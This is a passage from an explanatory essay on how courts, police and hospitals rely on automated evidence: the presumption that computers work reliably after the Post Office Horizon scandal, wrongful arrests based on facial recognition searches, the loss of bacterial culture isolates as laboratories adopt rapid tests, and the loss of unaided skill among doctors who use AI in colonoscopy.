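In 1997, the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main cause of error, which was people entering wrong information. Computers were also becoming so complex that it would be increasingly difficult to prove they worked properly. The party relying on a document often did not own the computer that produced it and could not vouch for that computer. A shop using a bank's records as evidence, for example, knows little about the bank's software.

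After the repeal, courts applied to computers a presumption they already used for other machines, such as speedometers. If a machine normally works, a court assumes it was working on the day in question unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Law Commission expected that a defendant could raise a doubt and that the prosecution would then have to prove the machine was reliable. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by wrong input.

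The point about other people's computers still holds, but it hardly applied to the Post Office, which had a contract with Fujitsu and could ask for the records. The belief that software faults are obvious was badly wrong. A broken speedometer may stick at zero or give a reading the driver can see is absurd, but Horizon could work normally for thousands of transactions and then duplicate one, leaving a balance that looked like any other.

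In theory, a defendant needs only some evidence that the software may have failed, and the burden of proof then returns to the prosecution. This is a modest requirement if both sides can examine the system, but it can be impossible to meet for someone who has only a till receipt and a balance that makes no sense.

### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones.

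The distinction makes sense for a text message, whose content a person wrote. It works less well for a breathalyser, which calculates the concentration of alcohol from a sensor's signal. A driver who disputes the reading faces much the same problem as a subpostmaster who disputes a balance. Breathalysers are easier to test, because a technician can give them a sample of known concentration. That is a reason to ask for the test results rather than to exempt the device.

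The government had still not announced a decision when the House of Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill on February 11, 2026. The official parliamentary record, Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, shows that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, said that Parliament had repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office wanted prosecutions to be easier. He also said that Fujitsu had an office devoted to altering subpostmasters' balances and amending the program.

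Restoring the old section might not have helped much. In 1993, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being a computer expert. In that case, a store detective had given evidence about a shop's tills. A Post Office or Fujitsu employee could presumably have vouched for Horizon in the same way.

The Post Office had also won convictions while section 69 was in force. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. According to Hansard, people in her village thought of her as a thief until the letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026. Other convictions from the 1990s involved Capture, an earlier accounting program that came on floppy disks and ran on individual computers. When campaigners first raised these cases, the Post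 Office said it had no information about Capture. It is now opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who has died. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the bill, accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but she objected to the breadth of section 69. Criminal courts now receive text messages, emails, medical records and driving-licence records every day, and she feared that requiring proof for all of them could bring the courts "to a standstill". According to Hansard, she was more open to a rule for convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

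That limit would need careful drafting. Misra falsified her accounts because Horizon showed a shortfall, but a prosecutor might argue that her admission of false accounting, rather than the computer evidence, was the main evidence of theft. Under a narrow reading of "solely or mainly", some of the people a faulty program had harmed most could lose the protection.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, had answered this objection before Levitt spoke. She pointed out that ministers in two successive governments had made nearly the same argument about delay in 2024. If computer evidence was everywhere, she said, that was also a reason not to leave it above the law. Chakrabarti withdrew her proposal, hoping the government would offer an alternative.

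### The revised proposal and the Criminal Procedure Rules

On March 10, Chakrabarti proposed a revised version that largely met the objection about delay. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages and medical records would have been admitted without extra work, because neither side would dispute them. Parties would have had to prove reliability mainly in contested cases.

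The second situation could have caused trouble because a judge who thinks computers rarely fail may regard a challenge as unreasonable when the defendant has no technical evidence. Beamish had described how June Tooby, a postmistress who used Capture and represented herself, told a judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but the judge dismissed her argument out of hand. The new proposal also required court rules that gave people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, so its effect would have depended heavily on whether those rules included access to the error log and other technical records.

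Arbuthnot said he had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of through the bill. He also read out comparisons with other countries from a letter she had sent him that day. French courts want proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. German courts accept a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot said in the debate, recorded by Hansard, that these countries were much more restrictive than Britain and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

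This is a fair reply to the claim that any stricter rule would paralyse the courts, though it does not show how burdensome the foreign rules are or how many errors they catch. The three rules also require different things. Showing that nobody has altered a file would not have exposed the duplicated deliveries at Dalmellington, because the false entries were in the original data. Germany's testing requirement comes closest to addressing the problem, provided the tests include the unusual key sequences that trigger such faults.

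The Conservative front bench and the Liberal Democrats supported removing the presumption, but Chakrabarti again withdrew her amendment, trusting Levitt to continue the work through the rules. According to Hansard, Kidron asked how a defendant could make a case under the new process "without having proper access to the system". She called the plan a quick fix and asked for a more careful review of the presumption. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but noted that the plan left the presumption in place.

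On May 1, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the group of judges, lawyers and others that writes the rules, considered a draft. *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved the draft with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debates.

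The draft deals with cases in which one computer system produces both hearsay and direct evidence, and is meant to help courts apply two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these, section 129, covers machine output that depends on information from a person, and requires the party using the output to prove that the information was accurate. A Horizon balance mixes the two kinds of evidence, since a clerk typed in the sales and the software calculated the total. Separating them could make prosecutors explain where each figure came from. But section 129 addresses wrong input, which was also the Law Commission's concern in 1997. It expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

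Procedural rules may not be able to go much further. In June, while discussing expert witnesses, the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence was admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law, so removing it would probably take an act of Parliament or a ruling by a senior court. The rules could still require prosecutors to disclose a program's known faults and any remote changes well before trial. The committee signed its next set of rules on June 12, but the minutes of that meeting, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, do not mention the draft on computer evidence. By then, the Victims and Courts Bill had become law without Chakrabarti's amendment.

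## Arrests based on facial recognition

When facial recognition software leads police to the wrong person, proof of innocence is often much easier to get than it was for the subpostmasters. Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, had bank records showing she was there when somebody defrauded banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. She still spent more than five months in jail in 2025.

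### How a search finds look-alikes

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers. It has been trained to produce similar numbers for two photographs of the same person, even if the lighting or expression differs. It compares the numbers with those for every face in a database, scores each one for similarity and returns the highest-scoring faces in order. An officer or analyst then decides whether to pursue any of them.

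Many programs let the user set a minimum score. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach this score. Multiplying the rate by the number of faces in the database gives the expected number of innocent people a search will return. With 10 million faces and a rate of one in a million, the expected number is about ten.

| Faces in the database | Innocent matches at 1 in 1 million | Innocent matches at 1 in 10 million |
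|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 |

If the culprit is in the database of 10 million, the list might contain that person and ten look-alikes. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A higher minimum score removes look-alikes, but the program misses more culprits, especially when the picture is poor. Some searches have no minimum and return a fixed number of candidates, no matter how weak the resemblance is.

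A match score is easy to misread. In 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. According to Hoodline (2026), a sergeant had described the search result as "a 93% match on facial features". Several people in a large database could score 93%, and at most one of them was the man at the restaurant, so the score didn't mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit.

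Facial recognition can be very accurate under good conditions. In 2018, NIST, the US measurement laboratory, reported that the best programs missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches when that person was in a database of 12 million people. Programs have improved since. But NIST's main test used portrait photographs such as mugshots, in which people face the camera in even light. A shop camera may film a moving person from above, with a hat hiding half the face. The 0.2% figure also excludes searches for people who are not in the database, and police rarely know in advance whether the culprit is in it.

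James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, estimated that if officers used the technology by itself to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". This is far worse than NIST's result, but both can be roughly right because they describe different pictures and searches.

### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

Craig's estimate appears in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed against Detroit on behalf of Robert Williams. In January 2020, police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him overnight (Jones, 2026). The software had wrongly identified him as a thief on a boutique's security footage. The complaint describes a grainy, badly lit picture of a man who was not looking at the camera. Williams is Black, and the complaint argues that the software is especially unreliable for Black people.

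Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams's. She had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person, so she was comparing his photograph with the same pictures the software had used.

A photo line-up works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance. If the line-up has six similar-looking people and the witness is guessing, an innocent suspect has about a one in six chance of being picked. A facial recognition search removes this protection because it selects the suspect for resembling the culprit. As the ACLU of Florida points out in Dillon's case, the other five will usually look less like the culprit. Even an honest witness with a good memory may then choose the innocent look-alike.

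A line-up can still provide some information, because a witness who saw the culprit in person may remember a feature that the camera missed and reject the suspect. That rejection would be a good reason to doubt the match, while a positive identification would be much weaker evidence in its favor.

Officers who compare the faces themselves don't provide an independent check, because the search has already picked out someone who looks like the suspect. Fingerprint examiners had the same problem when they compared Brandon Mayfield's print with the one from Madrid. In Maryland, police arrested Kimberlee Williams over a series of bank frauds. According to a bank investigator's memo, quoted in a letter about her case (ACLU, 2026), facial recognition software suggested her as the suspect. The investigator then compared her arrest photographs with the bank's footage. The ACLU of Maryland calls the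 officers' own visual check worthless because the software had selected her for her resemblance to the suspect. Two other counties also charged her because of the same misidentification, so the charges in all three counties came from one search and are not separate evidence against her.

Suppose a search returns the culprit and ten innocent people, and a second look at the photographs rules out none of them. Each person's chance of being the culprit is still 1 in 11, or 9%. Suppose police then check where each person was, using a method that wrongly places one innocent person in 100 at the scene but always places the culprit there. On average, 0.1 of the ten innocent people would pass this check along with the culprit, so someone who passed would be the culprit about 91% of the time (1 / 1.1).

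Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result and a line-up that directly followed it. They also need independent, reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used the software to obtain an arrest warrant.

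The line-up rule is the most valuable part of the settlement. A rule that only forbids arrests based "solely" on a search is easy to satisfy, because an officer can add a line-up and claim to have two pieces of evidence. Police did this in Dillon's case, obtaining a warrant with the search result and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

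### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

The search that led to Lipps began with a photograph on a fake identity card that somebody had used in a fraud in West Fargo, a separate city from Fargo with its own police. West Fargo's detectives searched for the face with software from Clearview AI, a company whose database contains billions of photographs from the internet. Sottile reports in CNN's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the search identified Lipps as a potential suspect and that West Fargo shared the result with Fargo's police.

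The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with surveillance photographs of the person at the bank as well as the photograph on the fake card. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged that someone who carries a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Even if the photograph had been of Lipps, a criminal could have copied it from the internet, so a correct match would not have shown who used the card.

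Zibolski told CNN that his investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but it is unclear what these were. Jay Greenwood, the public defender who represented Lipps in Fargo, told the local radio station KFGO that police looked at Facebook to see whether she resembled the woman in the video and did almost no other checking. West Fargo's police had the same search result but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence.

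A judge signed the warrant on July 1, 2025, and officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on July 14. She reached the county jail in Fargo on October 30. Prairie Public (2026), a North Dakota broadcaster, reports that Fargo police said they didn't know she was there until December 5. Her lawyer told them about the alibi evidence on December 12, and a detective interviewed her a week later. The charges had been dropped by December 23, and she left jail on December 24, 163 days after her arrest.

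The software was not the only reason Lipps was held that long. Fargo police say they cannot tell whether Tennessee held her over a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Zibolski also said his department could have resolved the case sooner if the jail had told it that she had arrived. But the frauds took place months before the warrant, so her bank records already existed when detectives applied for the warrant. They could have sought a court order for those records, or at least asked where she had been. Her lawyers said in a statement published by KFGO (2026) that they had seen no sign of anyone checking whether she had travelled, even though officers knew she lived in Tennessee.

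Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. On March 24, 2026, Zibolski admitted mistakes and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. By then his department had sent the surveillance photographs to a state centre with trained staff, which suggested other possible suspects. Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck on September 15. The city declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

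Zibolski also issued a temporary directive. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five requirements:

- Only the criminal investigation division may use the technology.
- A unit commander must approve each case before a search.
- Only state or federal bodies may run the search.
- Officers may not use another department's system.
- The unit commander must keep track of every search request.

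A commander might have noticed that the photograph came from a fake card. But none of the five rules requires a detective to check a suspect's whereabouts before seeking a warrant. A state centre may run a better search than West Fargo did, but it can still return an innocent look-alike.

### The Kentucky ruling

On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed with a lawsuit over a similar arrest. Osorio alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, relied on facial recognition to identify him as the person who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when the cheque was presented. A bank would normally know when a cheque was presented,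 so Kilmer could have asked Osorio where he was at that time before seeking a warrant.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He also claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects US officials from being sued for damages unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith rejected the claim for now, writing that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw good reason to think no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

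At this stage of a lawsuit, judges generally assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Meredith has not decided whether Kilmer relied on the software alone. If the case reaches trial, Kilmer could produce other evidence that he had at the time, and the court would have to ask whether that evidence was independent of the match.

### A source of leads

Police departments generally defend facial recognition as a source of leads. Reducing 10 million faces to eleven greatly helps a detective who has only a picture. A wrong lead does little harm if the detective rules the person out before making an arrest. For example, the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says in a policy text for police that the technology helps investigations and increases public safety, but warns that a search does not by itself establish *probable cause*, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

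A facial recognition lead can also help police find evidence that doesn't depend on the face match. In Cleveland, police searched the house of a man named Tolbert after such a lead, and charged him with murder based on what they found. But a few successes don't show how often the leads are right. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that police are adopting AI tools so quickly that "all agencies really have to rely on is vendor promises".

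The argument also depends on officers treating a lead only as a lead, and several did not. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already forbade officers to identify a suspect by facial recognition alone. In Florida, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system used in Dillon's case, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its training calls for independent investigation and that results are "never 'matches'". It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely solely on the search, and that any liability was the officer's. That may be a good legal defence, but it also means the training did not prevent the arrest.

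Jacksonville Beach police had a fairly independent check. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that they searched a database of licence-plate readings and found no sign that Dillon's vehicles were in the county around the time of the incident. He could have travelled in another car, but the restaurant's staff had described the suspect as a regular, and Dillon lived hours away. According to the complaint, the detective left these facts out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the picture.

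These cases show that officers sometimes ignore the rules, but not how often. If a detective checks a lead and drops it, no arrest or lawsuit follows. To measure compliance, an auditor would need a list of all searches, including those that led nowhere, and a record of what officers did after each one. Fargo's new record of search requests could be the start of such a list. Detroit's audit covers only cases in which police obtained a warrant.

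### How many wrongful arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. A January 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database had put the number at eight or more. The increase does not mean such arrests nearly doubled in 18 months, because some cases take years to come to light. Prosecutors in Montgomery County, Maryland, dropped the charges against Kimberlee Williams in October 2021, but the ACLU's letter about her case is dated April 2026.

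The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher. Many of the known cases involve people who could prove where they were. Common Dreams reports that Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail in Jacksonville over a stolen vehicle, until his time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox". An innocent person who had been home alone that day might have had no record to prove it, and might have pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner.

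Defendants may also never learn that police first connected them to the crime using facial recognition. Criminal Legal News explains that by the time defence lawyers see the evidence, the case may rest on things police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession. In the Cleveland murder case, police did not tell the judge who issued the search warrant that they had used facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Officers later testified that the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". The trial judge excluded the evidence from Tolbert's house, and prosecutors appealed.

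## Medical tests: lost bacterial cultures and doctors who lose practice

Angela Lipps's bank records existed whether or not a detective asked for them, but some evidence exists only if somebody produces it in time. When a patient has food poisoning, a laboratory can grow the bacteria from a stool sample only while it still has the sample. Over the past decade, many American laboratories have switched to rapid tests that identify the bacteria without growing them. This case does not involve AI, but it shows how a test that is better for each patient can leave public health officials with less evidence. In colonoscopy, AI may weaken a different check, the doctor's ability to spot a growth without help.

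### What a culture provides

To make a *culture*, a technician spreads part of the sample on a plate of nutrients and waits, usually for a day or more, for bacteria to grow. This produces an *isolate*, a living colony of one strain. A rapid test instead detects the germ's genetic material or other molecules. It can check for many germs at once, so the doctor doesn't have to guess which one to look for. *Culture-Independent Diagnostic Tests and the Future of Foodborne Disease Surveillance* (2024), a briefing by the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), adds that rapid tests cost less and need less labour.

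The isolate is mostly useful to other people. Technicians can expose it to antibiotics to learn which ones still work. They can also sequence its whole genome and share the result through PulseNet, a national network of laboratories. A rapid test would show only that patients in several states all had *Salmonella*. If sequencing shows that their strains are nearly identical, they probably ate the same food, and investigators can start looking for it.

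The US *Cyclospora* outbreaks of summer 2026 give some idea of how hard tracing is without isolates, because laboratories cannot grow this parasite. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 20,996 confirmed cases acquired in the country that summer, up from 1,180 a year earlier (*Cyclospora Case Data*, 2026). Investigators had to use a partial genetic comparison. They also relied largely on what patients told them, according to CIDRAP News' *A difficult-to-trace parasite, messaging missteps contribute to summer of overwhelming Cyclospora outbreaks*. They eventually traced one large outbreak to iceberg lettuce from a processor in Mexico. Investigators of bacterial outbreaks would face a similar difficulty without isolates, although rapid tests did not cause this one.

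### How many isolates have been lost

The best figures come from FoodNet, a partnership of the CDC with two other federal agencies and ten state health departments. It covers about 16% of the US population, and its staff regularly contact more than 700 laboratories to collect their diagnoses. *Reported Incidence of Infections Caused by Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food* (Shah, Jervis and colleagues, 2024) found that rapid tests detected 78% of the bacterial infections reported to FoodNet in 2023. A rapid test was the only evidence for 46% of all infections. The paper's counts give the following shares of infections that yielded an isolate.

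| Bacteria | 2010–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Salmonella* | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| *Campylobacter* | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| *Shigella* | 94% | 71% | 48% |
| *Yersinia* | 98% | 54% | 25% |
| All bacteria in FoodNet | 93% | 74% | 54% |

These percentages make the loss look larger than it is, because rapid tests also find infections that nobody would have diagnosed before. The number of *Yersinia* isolates rose from about 230 a year in 2016–2018 to 359 in 2023. For all the bacteria together, the number of isolates fell 11%, from about 17,600 a year to 15,700, while the number of known infections grew by 22%.

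The infections without isolates may also be less important. Tierney, Louis and colleagues (2026) found in *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* that laboratories diagnosed severe and outbreak-related cases by culture more often than mild or unconnected ones. The outbreak finding is weaker evidence for this because investigators use isolates to connect cases, and a patient without one is therefore more likely to be recorded as unconnected.

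### Reflex culture and who pays for it

Laboratories can use both rapid tests and culture. In *reflex culture*, a technician tries to grow bacteria from any sample that tests positive on a rapid test. The patient gets a quick diagnosis, and investigators may still get an isolate.

In 2023, laboratories attempted reflex culture for 68% of the infections that a rapid test found, down from 71% in 2016–2018. By Shah and colleagues' counts, only about 41% of the infections found by a rapid test yielded an isolate. A culture can fail even when the rapid test was right, because the bacteria may have died or been too few to grow. But some rapid tests give many false positives for *Vibrio*, a germ often found in shellfish, and repeated failures to grow it would be a reason to suspect the test. Reflex culture cannot reveal infections that a rapid test missed, because laboratories do it only after a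 positive result.

Once a hospital knows what the patient has, growing the bacteria mainly helps people elsewhere. APHL says this step, called reflex culture, adds expense and labour for both clinical and public health laboratories. Many clinical laboratories now skip it, which leaves the work to state and local public health laboratories. CDC's *FoodCORE Year Fourteen Summary*, which covers ten state and city health departments in 2024, reports that these laboratories have recovered isolates from a shrinking share of positive samples since 2019 and have taken longer to do so.

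Federal grants pay for much of this work. NPR's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cut the CDC's grants by 40% in 2025. The effects vary by state. Kentucky said it had lost 30% to 50% of its food safety staff, while Michigan fought the cuts in court and won.

APHL recommends that states consider requiring clinical laboratories to send in isolates or the original samples, and that the CDC consider helping with the cost. It also wants the CDC to keep developing ways to sequence bacteria directly from a patient's sample. If these methods become good enough to compare strains, laboratories may no longer need cultures to trace outbreaks.

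### A second count of E. coli infections

Officials also use FoodNet's counts to judge whether food is getting safer. A federal study covered in *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) found that reported *Campylobacter* infections rose from 16.2 per 100,000 people in 2016–2018 to 20.6 in 2023. People may have become ill more often, or laboratories may have detected more of the existing illness. The *Salmonella* rate hardly changed, but Tierney and colleagues warn that newly detected mild cases could be hiding a decline in severe ones.

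FoodNet's staff had foreseen this kind of problem with *E. coli* O157, a dangerous strain. Laboratories have to grow the bacteria to identify the strain, so if they stopped, O157 would seem to become rarer. According to *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*, a history of the programme, staff therefore also began counting cases of haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a serious complication that damages the kidneys. O157 causes most cases of HUS. Doctors diagnose HUS from the patient's condition, whatever test the laboratory used for the original infection.

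The second count helped in interpreting a drop in reported O157 infections, which were 28% lower in 2023 than in 2016–2018. But over the same period, the share of infections with this group of *E. coli* in which nobody identified the strain rose from 43% to 58%. If O157 had really declined by more than a quarter, HUS should have become rarer too, yet its rate among children remained stable in 2022, the latest year available. This suggests that at least part of the apparent decline came from the change in testing. The evidence is weak because FoodNet found only 61 cases of HUS that year, too few to rule out a real fall.

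Since July 1, 2025, FoodNet's sites have had to report only *Salmonella* and the group of *E. coli* that includes O157. Reporting the other six germs and HUS is now optional. CDC's *About FoodNet* says that other systems also monitor these infections and that the methods for detecting outbreaks have not changed. But the national system that still counts HUS does not record its cause.

*CDC Slashes FoodNet Surveillance From Eight Foodborne Pathogens to Two* (Henderson, 2025) reports that a CDC spokesperson blamed the reduction on inadequate funding. Barbara Kowalcyk, a food safety researcher at George Washington University, told Food Safety Magazine that FoodNet had never had enough money to track eight pathogens properly. The reduction probably did not worsen the *Cyclospora* outbreak, since FoodNet is meant to follow trends. Donald Schaffner of Rutgers University told Semafor that the reduction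 may still have deprived researchers of data that would help with future outbreaks.

### Three ways to check a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. The main targets are *adenomas*, polyps that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. Three sources of ground truth can expose mistakes.

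| Source of ground truth | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue examined after removal | Harmless growths that the doctor removed | Polyps that nobody saw |
| A second colonoscopy on the same patient | Polyps missed the first time | Polyps missed both times |
| Cancers that appear later | Missed polyps that became dangerous | Unnecessary removals, and missed polyps that stayed harmless |

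Hospitals routinely examine removed tissue, so the first source costs little extra. These examinations have already shown a drawback of the AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Removing them adds expense and worry without preventing cancer.

A second colonoscopy can reveal missed polyps, but it tends to understate how many there were. Suppose a group of patients has 100 polyps. The first examination finds 70, and the second finds 20 of the remaining 30. The doctors know of only 90, so they conclude that the first examination missed 22% (20/90), when it missed 30%. If the same AI assists both examinations and overlooks a certain kind of flat polyp, both will probably miss it. Repeating an unpleasant procedure is also hard to justify outside a trial.

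Later cancers matter most to patients, but they take years to appear. Even then, a doctor may be unable to tell whether the colonoscopy missed a polyp or the polyp grew afterwards. Trials have shown that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, particularly very small ones, but researchers still lack the long-term data to show whether this prevents deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* names large studies such as ACCEPT as a possible source of that data.

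Hospitals judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Hospitals can also use the rate to check whether doctors who have grown used to AI find fewer adenomas without it.

### The drop in unaided detection in Poland

Four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial introduced AI at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, they then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

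The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of their unaided colonoscopies before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI might have changed in those months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, existing trends and a different mix of patients as possible explanations for the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against attributing it to AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

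The study partly answers these objections. The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after exposure to AI. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that doctors saved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps. But neither point rules out a change that affected all patients between one season and the next, and the researchers acknowledged the limits of an observational study.

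They were surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher initial rates, and took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors can be affected. Another possible explanation is that some centres started with high rates partly by luck, in which case their rates would probably have fallen anyway.

If AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still performed about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in those three months, compared with about 42 before. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suggested to Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box may search the screen less actively without it. If so, regular unaided sessions might not preserve the skill, though they would still let a hospital measure it.

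A drop in unaided detection would also make the AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies when they use AI. That is almost six points higher than their unaided rate after the AI was introduced, but no higher than their rate before it.

### The Norwegian trial

A trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

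| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results before and after using it were almost the same. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage. Three of the six did worse at the end than at the start, and the other three did better.

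This does not refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also did not measurably help these doctors, so they may never have depended on it. The measure was weaker too, because the doctors estimated polyp size themselves and nobody had to confirm from the tissue that the polyps were adenomas.

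The two studies also tested different situations. In Poland, doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, while in Norway they had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI for a while. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI, but it would be less reassuring if the AI failed in the middle of a working day, because the doctors would then be in much the same position as those in Poland.

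Other research is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, though their growing experience could have masked a loss. In a Polish study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees taught with AI later scored better on quality measures than those taught without it.

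### Whether doctors still need the skill

If AI reliably finds more adenomas than doctors find alone, it may not matter that doctors get worse at finding them without it. Patients care about how many adenomas the doctor and the AI find together. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division, and preserving an obsolete skill takes time away from something more useful.

This argument is sound where the AI is clearly better, is nearly always available, and can be checked in some other way. In colonoscopy, the AI is not yet clearly better for every doctor or patient. Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit for experienced doctors, in line with some earlier studies of routine practice. They also warn that the AI's training images may not have covered the abnormal tissue seen in inflammatory bowel disease, which 13% of their patients had. Doctors need to be able to recognise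 such tissue when the AI has not marked it. Doctors also still have to steer the camera and expose the folds of the bowel, because the AI cannot flag a polyp that never appears on the screen.

Doctors' unaided skill is also one of the few quick checks on the AI. If a software update made the AI worse, a hospital that still did some colonoscopies without it could see the gap between aided and unaided detection rates shrink. A hospital that did none might not notice the problem until patients developed cancer years later.

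A hospital could keep this check by randomly assigning a small share of colonoscopies to be done without AI. The Norwegian results suggest that patients would lose little if experienced doctors did these examinations. The loss could be considerable with trainees, who found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Hospitals would also have to pool their results. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a five-point change, and a doctor who did 50 unaided examinations a year would take almost 14 years to reach that number.

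## Correcting AI measurements with a hand-checked sample

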